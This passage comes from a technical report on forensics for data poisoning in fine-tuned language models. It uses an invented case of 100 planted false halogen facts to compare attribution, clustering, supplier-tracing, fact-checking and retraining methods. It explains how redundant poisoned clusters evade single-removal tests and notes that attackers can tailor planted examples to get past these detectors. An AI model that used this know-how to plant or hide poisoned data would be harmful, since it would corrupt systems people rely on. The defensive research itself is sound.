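- the hidden state at the last token of the question, which summarises what the model has read
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the answer, which gives the direction in which that state would have to change to make the answer more likely

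The score is the cosine similarity between the joined vectors of the training example and the test answer. RepT uses the layer whose hidden states differ most from the previous layer's, or the last layer if none stands out. It measures how similar the two examples are inside the model, on the assumption that this similarity reflects influence. It does not estimate the effect of removing an example.

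RepT is also faster. In a test on harmful examples with Llama 2 7B and LoRA, the classic influence function took 20 hours, LESS took 34 minutes and RepT took 22 minutes. After full fine-tuning, LESS took 140 hours and RepT took 26 minutes. Other methods are also practical for a LoRA model and a small dataset. Jiao and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics card to score 5,473 examples for an 8-billion-parameter model with Grad-Dot, Grad-Sim or LESS. DataInf and EK-FAC did not scale to that model on their hardware.

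### A near-perfect result, and an easy test

Li and colleagues tested RepT on planted false facts, which they called "knowledge contamination". They mixed 900 ordinary instructions with 100 question-answer pairs containing a factual error and fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with LoRA. In one version, every answer that should have named silver (Ag) gave sodium (Na) instead. In the other, Korea replaced Canada, so that Korea celebrated Thanksgiving in October and shared the United States' telephone code. The models gave the planted error on 78–87% of 150 related questions, while models trained on clean data never gave it.

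The table shows the share of planted pairs among the highest-ranked examples in the silver version. Each range covers the three models, and a random ranking would give 10%.

| Method | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| RepT | 99–100% | 94–98% |
| Influence function | 76–98% | 35–43% |
| DataInf | 68–95% | 29–39% |
| TracIn | 72–94% | 37–46% |
| LESS | 36–55% | 18–23% |

RepT's precision over the top 100 results was 0.88–0.98 across both versions. The six other methods scored between 0.11 and 0.53, and the best of them was LoGra, which compresses gradients layer by layer. The weaker methods failed to list the whole cluster but were still useful for finding a first lead, since seven or more of the influence function's top ten results in the silver version were planted.

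This cluster was unusually easy to trace because the researchers' instructions for generating the false pairs required each answer to contain the same wrong word. An investigator who saw the model answer "Na" could have searched 1,000 examples for it. Li and colleagues didn't include a text search among the six methods they compared with RepT, so their results don't show whether RepT would have beaten one. The halogen cluster has no such shared word, and even "iodine" appears in many correct pairs.

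The ordinary instructions made the test even easier. Li and colleagues drew them at random from a general-purpose collection, with requests such as tips for staying healthy, so few can have been correct statements about silver. A method could have scored well by picking out short factual questions about silver, without detecting anything false. The experiment did not test the chemistry company's task, which is to separate 100 false halogen pairs from 400 true ones.

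Results from *DATE-LM* suggest that attribution methods can fail to distinguish examples that have the same effect from examples that only share a subject and style. In its test on harmful examples, a method that compares only hidden states scored 0.989 out of 1 with an 8-billion-parameter model when the other data was harmless conversation. When Jiao and colleagues added harmful requests followed by proper refusals, that score fell to 0.585, and the score for LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. Scores for classifiers trained to recognise harmful text hardly changed. RepT was not in the comparison, but it relies partly on the same hidden states.

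### Text search as a baseline

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query. It gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less for each repetition of a word, and penalizes long texts. It needs no access to the model and takes seconds on a dataset of this size. Any attribution method that takes hours to run should find something that BM25 does not.

On FTRACE, an older benchmark, attribution methods did much worse than BM25, a word-matching method. The training data contained about ten supporting statements for each tested fact. BM25 placed 78–87% of them in its top 50, depending on the model, while the best gradient-based result in Jiao and colleagues' runs was 26%. A statement that supports a fact usually shares most of its words with a question about that fact, so word matching works well on this benchmark.

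A method that finds more supporting texts may still be worse at finding influential ones. Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the models. Removing LESS's examples made the models lose more of the facts than removing BM25's, even though BM25's list contained more of the supporting statements.

Jiao and colleagues therefore built a counterfactual task that weakens the link between shared words and supporting evidence. They chose 20 entities, such as companies, countries and professions, from a collection of simple facts and consistently replaced each with a wrong but related one in half of its training examples. With 3,000 irrelevant facts added, the set had 5,473 examples. In one example on the dataset's Hugging Face page (PerAsperaAd, *Counterfact*), the composer Peter Josef von Lindpaintner is known for performing "thriller" instead of "opera". The test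 used questions for which the model gave the planted replacement in all five attempts. One model, for instance, answered that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada instead of Italy. In a corrupted training example, the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. The two statements share hardly any words apart from the wrong country.

This is closer to the halogen problem than the silver test, because false statements are mixed with true ones of the same kind. The table shows what share of the supporting examples each method placed in its top 50.

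| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Grad-Dot | 46.6% | 46.5% | 22.6% |
| Grad-Sim | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| LESS | 50.0% | 57.3% | 49.1% |
| DataInf | 47.2% | 47.5% | – |
| EK-FAC | 46.5% | 48.5% | – |

The figures look low partly because the test counts only the corrupted examples ranked in the top 50. If the corrupted examples were spread evenly across replacements, each replacement would have about 62, so even a perfect ranking would find only about 80% of them. Grad-Sim's 63% on the largest model is therefore a good result. The methods that use curvature did no better than Grad-Sim, which does not use it.

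In Jiao and colleagues' tests, attribution beats BM25 in most cases. But on the largest model, hidden-state similarity, which they count as a baseline, equals Grad-Sim and is well ahead of LESS and Grad-Dot. These results don't support their conclusion that attribution consistently beats the simpler baselines. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the tests used only 66, 36 and 115 questions.

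BM25 did much better at finding a first example than at finding all of them. The benchmark also scores the rank of the first supporting example, giving 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. BM25 averaged 0.68–0.83 on this measure, so it usually ranked a supporting example at or near the top. An investigator who needs one planted pair to start from can reasonably try a text search first.

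In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) repeated the test on Pythia 1B and obtained almost identical figures for the gradient-based methods. BM25's average for the first supporting example was 0.58, against 0.77 in the original, which suggests that text search depends a good deal on its settings. Their method calculates gradients for a small sample of examples and trains a compact text model to reproduce the resulting ranking. It found 46% of the supporting examples in under 8 minutes, including setup, while LESS took 43 minutes to find 50%. It loses much of its accuracy on kinds of data it was not trained on, so for a dataset of 10,000 pairs the company might as well calculate the gradients directly.

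### Facts that the model has learned too well

Gradient-based methods are particularly weak at tracing planted facts, because an answer token's contribution to the gradient shrinks with 1 − p as its probability p rises. Once the model gives the planted answer with 99% probability, that token contributes only 1% of what it did originally, and an attribution method applied to the finished model measures only this remainder. A clean pair whose answer has a probability of 50% can have a gradient 50 times as large because the model has learned it less well.

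In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value, so the model could not have learned the answers earlier. TRAK, another method based on compressed gradients, found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 did. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient-based methods did poorly throughout. After the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. BM25 still did well because each invented function had a unique name.

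The researchers traced part of the problem to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the score for the whole document mixes them with many that don't. They made two changes. One was to keep only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The other was to calculate the gradients from a different loss, the negative log-odds:

L_nlo = −log(p / (1 − p)), for which ∇L = (1 − p) ∇L_nlo

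Here L is the ordinary loss, −log p. The gradient of L_nlo cancels the factor 1 − p, so well-learned tokens count fully again. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, Grad-Dot found 1% of the right documents. Token selection alone raised this to 30%, the new loss alone to 35%, and both together to 100%.

Some of this improvement should carry over to question-answer pairs. When the answer is a sentence, the word "iodine" is one token among perhaps a dozen, and the model may have learned it thoroughly after several passes through the data. Dividing by the length of the gradient, as Grad-Sim does, cancels the factor only when the answer is a single token. Pairs are much shorter than documents, though, so averaging should do less harm. A planted claim about iodine also competes with facts the model already knew, unlike the invented functions, and the model may never become as confident of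 it.

### What high-scoring examples contain

A pair can score highly for the wrong answer without containing anything false. Sindlinger and colleagues examined this in pre-training, using small GPT-2-style models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that supported certain facts. They kept only the facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, which left 261 facts when the corpus was Wikipedia. The removed sentences must explain why only the first model learned these facts, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

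Influence methods only sometimes found training sentences that mentioned both of the things a fact connects, such as Paris and France. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences for a Wikipedia fact mentioned both. In a second corpus, the figure was 35%. In the Wikipedia lists, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two, such as Paris without France, and a few contained only the relation, such as "capital of", with neither name.

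About 22% were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same size, which lets a single name dominate the gradient of a very short text. So although cosine similarity stops short answers from scoring high because their gradients are large, it can still favour short texts.

The scores may still be correct despite these results. A model that has read "Paris" thousands of times may be more inclined to answer "Paris", so sentences about Paris alone may have contributed to the answer. Similarly, honest pairs about iodine could make the assistant more likely to answer "iodine", and a correct attribution method would rank some of them highly. The experiment used small models, one training run per setting and facts scattered over billions of tokens, so the proportions may be quite different for a fine-tuning set that states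 the false claims outright. But the company would face the same difficulty, because it is looking for false pairs and the ranking measures only influence.

One way to reduce this problem is to score each training example on the wrong answer and on the right one, then subtract:

ΔI(z) = I(z, wrong answer) − I(z, right answer)

An honest pair about halogens may make every halogen answer more likely, in which case subtracting its score for the right answer from its score for the wrong one leaves little. A planted pair makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely, so the difference is larger than either score. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order. The subtraction was essential for tracing two of their four grammatical patterns but changed the rankings for facts much less. It requires computing one more gradient per question, and the company already has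 both answers from comparing the assistant with the base model.

### Using more than one ranking

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. The methods used gradients, hidden states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately well among methods that used the same kind of information, but agreement across different kinds was low and varied by task.

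Running Grad-Sim after LESS therefore adds little independent confirmation. A training example is a stronger suspect if it ranks highly for a wrong answer by both gradients and shared words. An example that ranks highly only by gradients is still worth checking, because it may be one that a text search cannot find, such as a false claim about atomic size that led the assistant to a wrong answer about displacement.

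The company can make the task easier by ranking only the 500 halogen pairs instead of all 10,000. This removes the pairs that are easiest to reject, so published tests will overstate the precision the company can expect. If half of the top 50 were planted, a chemist would find 25 false pairs by reading them, compared with about 10 by reading 50 pairs at random. The chemist still has to check each statement, because a true claim about iodine can get a high score and a false claim that the model has learned well can get a low one. The company should also keep a broader ranking, in case some of the responsible pairs are about atomic size or oxidation and never mention a halogen.

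## Finding the planted examples as a group

Scoring training pairs one at a time can miss a planted cluster, because if one pair is removed, the others can still teach the model the false fact. An investigator may therefore have to look for the planted pairs as a group.

### How a cluster hides from single removals

Suppose the assistant calls iodine the most electronegative halogen whenever its training data contains at least 30 of the 100 planted pairs. Removing any one pair leaves 99, so the answer stays wrong. The assistant answers "fluorine" only after the company removes 71 pairs. The effects of the 100 single removals therefore add up to zero, even though removing all 100 pairs together corrects the answer.

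An investigator who had found 70 planted pairs could remove them, retrain, see no improvement and wrongly conclude that none of the 70 had contributed. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result for image classifiers. Goel and colleagues found that retraining without a random half of the poisoned images left a simple backdoor in place, while retraining without all of them removed it.

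The threshold applies to the model's answer, while the probability behind the answer changes more gradually. With all 100 pairs, the model might give "iodine" a probability of 99%, and with 30 pairs, 51%. The answer is the same, but the loss on it rises from 0.01 to 0.67. Investigators should therefore measure probabilities as well as right and wrong answers. Even so, removing one pair out of 100 hardly changes a probability of 99%. This probably helps explain why attribution became much worse in Yu and colleagues' experiments when 50 documents taught the same fact instead of one.

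### Adding up single influences

The simplest estimate of a group effect is the sum of the members' influence scores. For a set of examples S it is

I(S) = Σ_{z∈S} I(z) = (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_{z∈S} g_z

Once the single scores exist, an investigator can add them up for thousands of candidate groups at almost no cost. The weakness of the sum lies in H, the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset, which includes the curvature that the group itself supplies. Removing the group removes that part too. A more accurate estimate, the one-step Newton approximation, replaces H with the curvature that the remaining examples supply:

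H_rest = H − (1/n) Σ_{z∈S} H_z

where H_z is the curvature of one example's loss.

In a hypothetical example, 100 planted pairs each contribute 1 unit of curvature along the direction in which they move the weights, and the rest of the data contributes 25, for a total of 125. Dividing by 125 instead of 124 makes no practical difference when estimating the effect of a single pair. But summing the estimates for all 100 pairs still divides by 125 when the correct divisor for the group is 25, so the sum understates the group's effect fivefold.

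Ranking groups by their sums can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose 100 honest pairs act along another direction, where other examples supply 900 of the 1,000 units. The pairs' true effect is then about 1.1 times their sum. If that sum is three times the cluster's, the honest group ranks first, even though its true effect is 3.3 times the cluster's sum and the cluster's is 5 times. The sum is least accurate when a group is the main source of information on its subject, which an attacker can arrange by choosing questions that no honest pair answers.

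Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the sum against actual retraining. They used five datasets, on subjects from spam to hospital readmissions, and built 1,700 groups in each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They made the test hard by choosing examples likely to act together, such as those with shared features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test case. The sums were often far from the true effects, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. When removing a group raised the test loss, the sum usually underestimated the increase, so an investigator who scores the wrong answer can use it as a rough lower bound.

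These results come from logistic regression and its multi-class version, whose loss has a single minimum. The loss of a fine-tuned language model isn't guaranteed to have one, and Koh and colleagues show that the good ordering can fail even for the kind of model they studied. The sum also doesn't indicate which groups to try. With 500 halogen pairs, there are far too many possible sets of 100 to score them all, so the investigator needs a way to propose candidates.

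### Clumps in the activations

Two methods from 2018 find candidate groups without starting from a wrong answer. Both assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the model, and they examine one class of a classifier's training data at a time, such as all the images labelled "dog".

Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, looks for a direction. The investigator runs the examples of one class through the model, records the activation h of each at the last hidden layer and subtracts the class average μ. Singular value decomposition then gives the direction v along which the activations vary most. Each example gets the score

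s = (vᵀ(h − μ))²

and the investigator removes the examples with the highest scores. Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, instead divides each class into two clusters. If the two are clearly distinct, it treats the smaller as poisoned.

How much planted examples stand out depends on their share of the examples under study. If they make up a share ε and lie at a distance d from the rest, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance. For 100 planted pairs among 10,000, this is about 0.01d². Among only the 500 halogen pairs, which include all 100 planted ones, it is 0.16d², or 16 times as much. Narrowing the data to a suspect subject therefore helps these methods a lot.

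However, their results on images are discouraging. The *Δ-Influence* experiments tested both methods on classifiers trained on 50,000 small images, at most 1% of them poisoned. Activation clustering found 99% of the poisoned images in one test, but only 2.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Those figures imply it flagged about 22,500 images, nearly half the dataset.

For question-answer pairs, the investigator would have to group the examples by subject instead of by class. The greatest variation among the halogen pairs may well be between questions about boiling points and questions about reactivity, so a cluster would not in itself be evidence of falsehood. The finished model is also a poor place to look, because Slocum and colleagues' probes mostly classified plausible planted facts as true once the model had learned them. The base model has not learned them and may still separate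 the false halogen pairs from the true ones, though this is a conjecture. An investigator should treat any cluster as a set of pairs to read and check.

### Working back from a wrong output

Starting from a known wrong output gives the search more to go on. Poison Forensics, which Shan and colleagues published in 2022, works by elimination. As Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe it, the method begins with the whole training set under suspicion and then repeats three steps:

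1. Cluster the remaining suspects by their gradients.
2. Approximately unlearn each cluster and check the wrong output.
3. Clear every cluster whose unlearning leaves the wrong output unchanged.

The procedure stops when it can clear nothing more. With exact removal in step 2, it could fail badly on the halogen cluster. If the clustering split the planted pairs into two groups of 50, removing either group would leave 50 pairs, well above the threshold of 30. The procedure would then clear both groups, and so every planted pair.

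Approximate unlearning makes this less likely, because it does more than take examples away. It trains the model towards an even spread over all possible answers on the examples in question, which counteracts the planted pairs that remain. Rose and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which no clean example contains the attacked input. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability p, there are C possible answers, and the method unlearns a share r of the poisoned examples, the new probability is

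p′ = p + r(1/C − p)

With p = 1, C = 10 and r = ½, the probability drops to 0.55, whereas retraining without that half would leave it at 1. So a cruder form of removal can reveal a redundant cluster that exact removal misses.

Renormalised influence, by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), avoids removal. It adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, as TracIn does, but measures them by cosine, as Grad-Sim does. Because it compares each training example with the wrong output directly, an example's score at a given checkpoint doesn't depend on how many copies of it the dataset contains. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the scores to find the attack's target when nobody has reported one. They score the training examples against many test inputs and look for an input on which a small set scores far above the rest. This could help the chemistry company sort the assistant's 60 wrong halogen answers,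 since only planted errors should have such a set behind them. However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that both this method and Poison Forensics do worse when the training data is unbalanced, as fine-tuning sets often are.

### Influence that collapses

Δ-Influence calculates every training example's influence on the wrong output, alters the test input, and calculates the influence again. For an image, the alteration is a random new label plus a blur, a rotation or a change of colour. A poisoned example supports the link between this input and this wrong label, so its influence should drop sharply when the alteration breaks that link. Clean examples should show no consistent change. The method repeats the comparison with many alterations and flags an example if its influence drops by more than a set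 amount in nearly all of them.

The table gives results for three attacks on each of two image datasets, with ranges over the six tests.

| Method | Poisoned images found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 35–97% | 0.3–3.6% |
| Activation clustering | 55–100% | 0.3–2.2% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 17–100% | 0.4–3.2% |
| Δ-Influence | 19–100% | 2.1–37% |

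After retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six tests. The next best methods achieved this in three. But even Δ-Influence flagged mostly clean images. An image classifier with 50,000 training examples can lose a few thousand without much harm. A company that removed most of its correct halogen pairs along with the planted ones would lose much of the data that teaches the model the correct facts.

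Starting from more wrong outputs reduces the share of flagged examples that are clean. On a set of larger images, 49% of the flagged images were poisoned when the search started from one misclassified test image, 67% when it started from five, and about the same when it started from ten. The company has at least 29 new errors on halogens, so it can start from several.

One result seems to contradict the threshold picture. In an attack on a single test image, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisoned training images, yet removing the images it flagged ended the attack. Removing the other 81% of the poisoned images had no effect. The paper concludes that a few poisoned images caused nearly all the damage. That may be true, but by the paper's figures, the flagged set contained nearly 3,000 images, of which fewer than 100 were poisoned. Removing thousands of images chosen for their influence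 on one prediction might change that prediction even if none were poisoned.

For planted facts, the investigator would change the answer instead of the label. They would score each pair on "iodine" and again on other halogens, over several rewordings of the question, and flag the pairs whose scores drop sharply nearly every time. This extends the earlier method of subtracting right-answer scores from wrong-answer scores. In five of the six image tests, changing only the label found at least as many poisoned images as the full method, but it flagged more clean images in all six, so the rewordings are worth the extra computing time.

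### Tests on language models

Most of this work was done on image classifiers, and its figures are mainly of historical interest. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested renormalised influence on text, using film-review classification. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) extended the idea of altering the test input to small generative models. Li planted 1,000 examples among 50,000, replacing people's names with "James Bond" and labelling the text as positive. The detector compares influence scores before and after adding words that reverse the test input's sentiment. A normal example's influence should change sign, so Li flags examples whose influence is strong and keeps its sign.

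Li's test flags influence that persists after the alteration, whereas Δ-Influence flags influence that disappears. This is because Li's test changes the meaning but keeps the name "James Bond", so an example that taught the model to react to the name keeps its influence. Planted facts have no trigger that could survive the alteration, so Δ-Influence is the better method to follow for tracing them.

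The detection results are weak. Li's method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were planted, while a random selection would have contained 2%. Li reports that retraining without the 653 brought the model's share of positive classifications back to about the level of a clean run, although 977 planted examples remained. Showing that the detector's selection caused this would require a comparison with removing 653 random examples. A second test used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and school mathematics problems, 1% of them poisoned. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were planted, and 15 of the top 100. Removing those 100 stopped the planted output completely, although most of the planted examples remained.

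Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change what the scores refer to. They replace the wrong answer with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as malice. With a as the activation on a test prompt, a training example's score becomes

I_v(z) = ∇(vᵀa)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

up to sign. This estimates how much the example strengthens the concept in general, so a training example need not share words with the test prompt to score highly. They tested it on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, including wrong medical advice and faulty mathematics. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced malicious replies more than the same procedure with ordinary influence functions did.

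Kowal and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to group training examples. This is a separate network that breaks activations down into features that each tend to represent one recognisable theme. They put examples that activate the same feature in the same group and compared the groups' influence. For a reply that recommended violent revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to themes such as legal terms and tax relief, which matched incidental wording in the reply. Concept Influence pointed to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole themes from the training data again worked better when Concept Influence was used to choose them.

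Working with directions can also be fast. Scoring 1,000 examples took nearly 20 minutes with Concept Influence, but under a minute with a shortcut that only measures how far each example's activation points along v. The shortcut worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour under test, but it sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics.

The difficulty in applying this to the halogen cluster is choosing v. Researchers can find a direction for malice by comparing malicious replies with harmless ones, but there may be no direction for being wrong about halogens. Using a theme such as electronegativity would group false pairs with true ones. The experiments also measured conduct rather than factual accuracy, and half their data was bad instead of 1%. They show that grouping by meaning is feasible in a language model, but an investigator looking for planted facts would still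 have to separate the false members of each group from the true ones.

### Grouping by supplier

Records of who supplied each pair provide ready-made groups. The natural test is to remove one supplier's data at a time and see whether the wrong answers disappear, but Rose and colleagues prove that this can fail even when the removal is exact. Let the clean data have loss L_c and the poisoned data L_p. Training on a mixture minimises

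αL_c + (1 − α)L_p

where α is the clean share. Suppose some model achieves the lowest possible loss on both kinds of data. Then every model that minimises the mixture must do so too, whatever the value of α, provided it lies strictly between 0 and 1. If three suppliers have each planted the same falsehoods, removing one of them changes only α. The set of best models stays exactly the same, and the supplier appears innocent. The same then happens with the other two.

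The theorem assumes that the clean and poisoned data don't contradict each other. Planted facts meet this condition when no honest pair answers the same questions. When honest pairs do, the earlier loss formula applies, and a fully trained model gives the false answer in proportion to its share of the pairs. If three suppliers each planted five pairs on a question that ten honest pairs answer correctly, the false share is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Removing one supplier lowers it to 10 out of 20, or 50%, a visible drop. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the minimum loss. Fine-tuning normally stops earlier, so the number of planted pairs will matter somewhat even when no honest pairs answer the same questions.

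UTrace scores each supplier on gradient similarity to the wrong output, without removing any data. It averages only the k most similar examples from each supplier, with k usually set to 32. Averaging all of a supplier's examples would dilute the signal if, for example, only 90 of its 1,000 pairs were planted. Detection can be sensitive to k. In one image test with four poisoned suppliers out of ten, doubling k to 64 cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to below 40%.

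The attack most like a cluster of planted facts mislabeled a set of similar images. The detection rates below use a threshold set so that clean suppliers would rarely be accused.

| Poisoned suppliers, of 10 | UTrace | Unlearning one supplier at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 92% |
| 2 | 63% | 55% |
| 3 | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 24% | 1.6% |

Unlearning worked better with one poisoned supplier but was almost useless with four. Even with four, both methods ranked the poisoned suppliers at or near the top. The ranking is therefore a good guide to whose data to check first, but failing to flag a supplier doesn't show that its data is clean. In a test with a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, UTrace detected 81% of poisoned suppliers, compared with 5% for unlearning.

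A supplier can also score highly for innocent reasons. A halogen specialist who wrote most of the honest pairs about iodine might do so because many of those pairs resemble the answer "iodine". Jia and colleagues address this problem in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without handing over their data. They score each participant twice, once on the wrong output and once on an unrelated input with the same label. Honest participants with many examples of that label score highly on both, whereas attackers score highly mainly on the wrong output. The chemistry company could also score suppliers on a second question whose correct answer is "iodine", such as which halogen is solid at room temperature and common in antiseptics.

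The amount of data a supplier contributed does not reliably indicate its influence on the model either. Koh and colleagues applied influence functions to a language dataset written by crowdworkers and found that a worker's influence was unrelated to the number of examples they had written.

An attacker who knows which of these methods the company uses can often design the planted examples to get past it.

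### Checking the facts directly

All these methods look for the effects of planted pairs. But the pairs are false statements in readable text, so a chemist can look them up. Checking 500 halogen pairs at two minutes each would take about 17 hours, probably less time than an engineer would need to set up an influence method and interpret its output. The chemist's list of false pairs would also contain few honest pairs.

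Fact-checking takes even less time when combined with supplier records. If one supplier contributed 150 halogen pairs, 90 of them planted, a chemist who read ten at random would expect six to be false and would almost always find at least one. Checking ten pairs from each of ten suppliers would take a little over three hours. This works poorly without a suspect subject. If the 90 planted pairs were part of a set of 1,000 covering all of chemistry, a random sample of ten would contain none of them 39% of the time.

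For larger datasets the company could give a language model a set of textbooks and have it check each pair against them, but finding the damaged subject first saves more work than improving the checker. Suppose the checker catches 90% of false pairs and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Among the 500 halogen pairs it would flag 90 planted pairs and 20 true ones, so 82% of the flagged pairs would be planted. Among all 10,000 pairs it would flag the same 90 planted pairs and 495 true ones, so only 15% would be planted.

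The company can check the halogen pairs without a reference source by asking the base model all 500 training questions and setting aside the pairs whose answers differ from the model's. The base model answers 74% of the halogen test questions correctly. If the training questions are about as hard, it will disagree with roughly 104 of the 400 honest pairs and 74 to 100 of the 100 planted ones, depending on how often its wrong answers match the planted ones. Planted pairs would then make up between 42% and 49% of those set aside, compared with 20% of all halogen pairs.

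The company can improve on this by ranking the disagreements by their strength. If a is the base model's own answer to question x and y is the answer in the training pair, the gap is

log p_b(a | x) − log p_b(y | x)

A large gap means that the pair contradicts an answer to which the base model gave a high probability. A small gap suggests that the pair adds information the base model lacked, which is what the company wanted from fine-tuning. The finished model won't work for this comparison because it has learned the planted answers and gives them a high probability. Ranking by loss also failed in Li's sentiment test, where none of the 1,000 training examples with the highest loss was planted.

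Both checks become unreliable for obscure facts. The base model may have learned nothing about a rare halogen compound, so its answers may conflict with honest and planted pairs alike, and a textbook may not cover the compound. New facts are even harder to check, because they are missing from the base model's training data and may not be in reference works yet. They are also the facts that Slocum and colleagues' models absorbed most completely. Disputed facts have no agreed answer to check against. For example, published estimates of the boiling point of astatine, the heaviest naturally occurring halogen, differ because nobody has ever made enough of it to measure. For facts like these, the group methods may be the only way to narrow the search, and the investigator might have to ask a suspected supplier for evidence.

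A fact-check can also miss harmful pairs, such as the misconceptions labelled "false" in the earlier example. Attribution could still give those pairs high scores for the wrong answers, so high-scoring pairs that pass the fact-check are worth rechecking.

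## Testing a suspected cluster by removing it and retraining

Suppose the chemist and the attribution methods have identified 100 false pairs about halogens. These pairs may not have caused the 30-point loss, because the assistant might have learned its errors from other pairs, or somebody might have edited its weights. Counterfactual removal tests the link directly by retraining without the suspected pairs.

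### The protocol

A single retraining proves little, because two runs on identical data can differ by a point or more and any removal changes the training in several ways at once. The company needs several runs and something to compare them with:

1. Fix the recipe: the base model, training code, learning rate and number of passes through the data.
2. Retrain on the complete dataset.
3. Retrain without the suspects.
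4. Retrain without equally many random pairs, drawing a new random set for each run.
5. Retrain without equally many true pairs on the same subject, matched to the suspects for length, format and obscurity.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with several seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the data.
7. Score every model on the same new questions, about both the targeted and the control capability.

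Retraining on the complete dataset shows whether the training recipe reproduces the damage. If the retrained models score 80% on halogens, the data did not cause the loss, and the company should check whether its records of the recipe are wrong or somebody tampered with the weights.

Removing 100 random pairs controls for the side effects of retraining on slightly less data. Training is a little shorter, different pairs share a batch, and some of the assistant's old errors disappear by chance while new ones appear. But only about five of the random pairs are on halogens, one of them planted, so this control can't rule out that dropping any 100 halogen pairs would have helped. That could happen because fine-tuning on true but obscure facts can also lower accuracy. Removing 100 true halogen pairs tests for this. If the score recovers just as well, the falsehood of the suspected pairs did not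 cause the harm.

The test questions have to be new because the investigator chose the suspected examples for their influence on particular wrong answers. Even if the retrained model gets those answers right, the removal could have corrected only them and left the wider damage in place.

Testing the control capability helps catch a retraining run that failed. Rosser and Lee describe such a run in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They wanted to stop a model from bringing up ethical theories, and one of their data removals seemed to work. But the run had barely fine-tuned the model, which scored like the version before fine-tuning on every other behaviour they measured.

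*From Reweighting to Rewriting* kept the data in the same order in every run so that reshuffling could not cause any differences, but this means the result holds for only that order. A company that can do five runs per condition should use five different orders.

### The halogen runs

In the invented example, five training runs without the suspected cluster score 79, 81, 80, 78 and 82% on questions about halogens. Five runs with randomly chosen examples removed instead score 50, 49, 52, 51 and 48%. The table adds invented averages for the other conditions.

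| Retrained on | Halogens | Other chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 pairs | 50% | 77% |
| All but the 100 suspects | 80% | 78% |
| All but 100 random pairs | 50% | 77% |
| All but 100 true halogen pairs | 48% | 77% |

Removing the suspected cluster raises the halogen score by 30 points compared with random removal, or by 29 after subtracting the 1-point gain in other chemistry. Removing true halogen pairs lowers the score slightly, as expected when the assistant has fewer correct examples to learn from.

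The error from seeds follows from the spread within each group. Both groups have a variance s² of 2.5, so the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(2.5/5 + 2.5/5) = 1 point

A simpler check doesn't use a formula for the spread. If the suspects made no difference, all 252 ways of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only one puts the five highest scores in the group without the suspects, so the probability of getting that result by chance is 0.4%. With three runs per group the probability is 1 in 20, and with two it is 1 in 6, so three is about the minimum.

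Detecting a smaller effect takes more runs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference D at the 5% level, the company needs about 2(1.64 + 1.28)²s²/D² runs per group. With this spread, that is 5 runs for a 3-point difference and 43 for a 1-point difference.

The seed error covers only the questions the company happened to ask. Estimating the damage to halogen knowledge in general also means allowing for the choice of questions, and extra runs don't reduce that error because every model answers the same ones. Suppose there are 200 questions, and the models trained without the suspects get right everything that the others do, plus a further 30%. The difference is then 1 on 30% of the questions and 0 on the rest, which gives a standard error of

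√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 3.2 points

If success in one group is unrelated to success in the other, the standard error is 4.5 points. The squares of independent errors add, so the total standard error lies between √(3.2² + 1²) ≈ 3.4 and √(4.5² + 1²) ≈ 4.6 points. Even with the larger figure, the 95% interval runs from about 21 to 39 points, so the suspected data plainly did harm. The company could measure the harm more precisely by writing more questions.

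### When removal changes nothing

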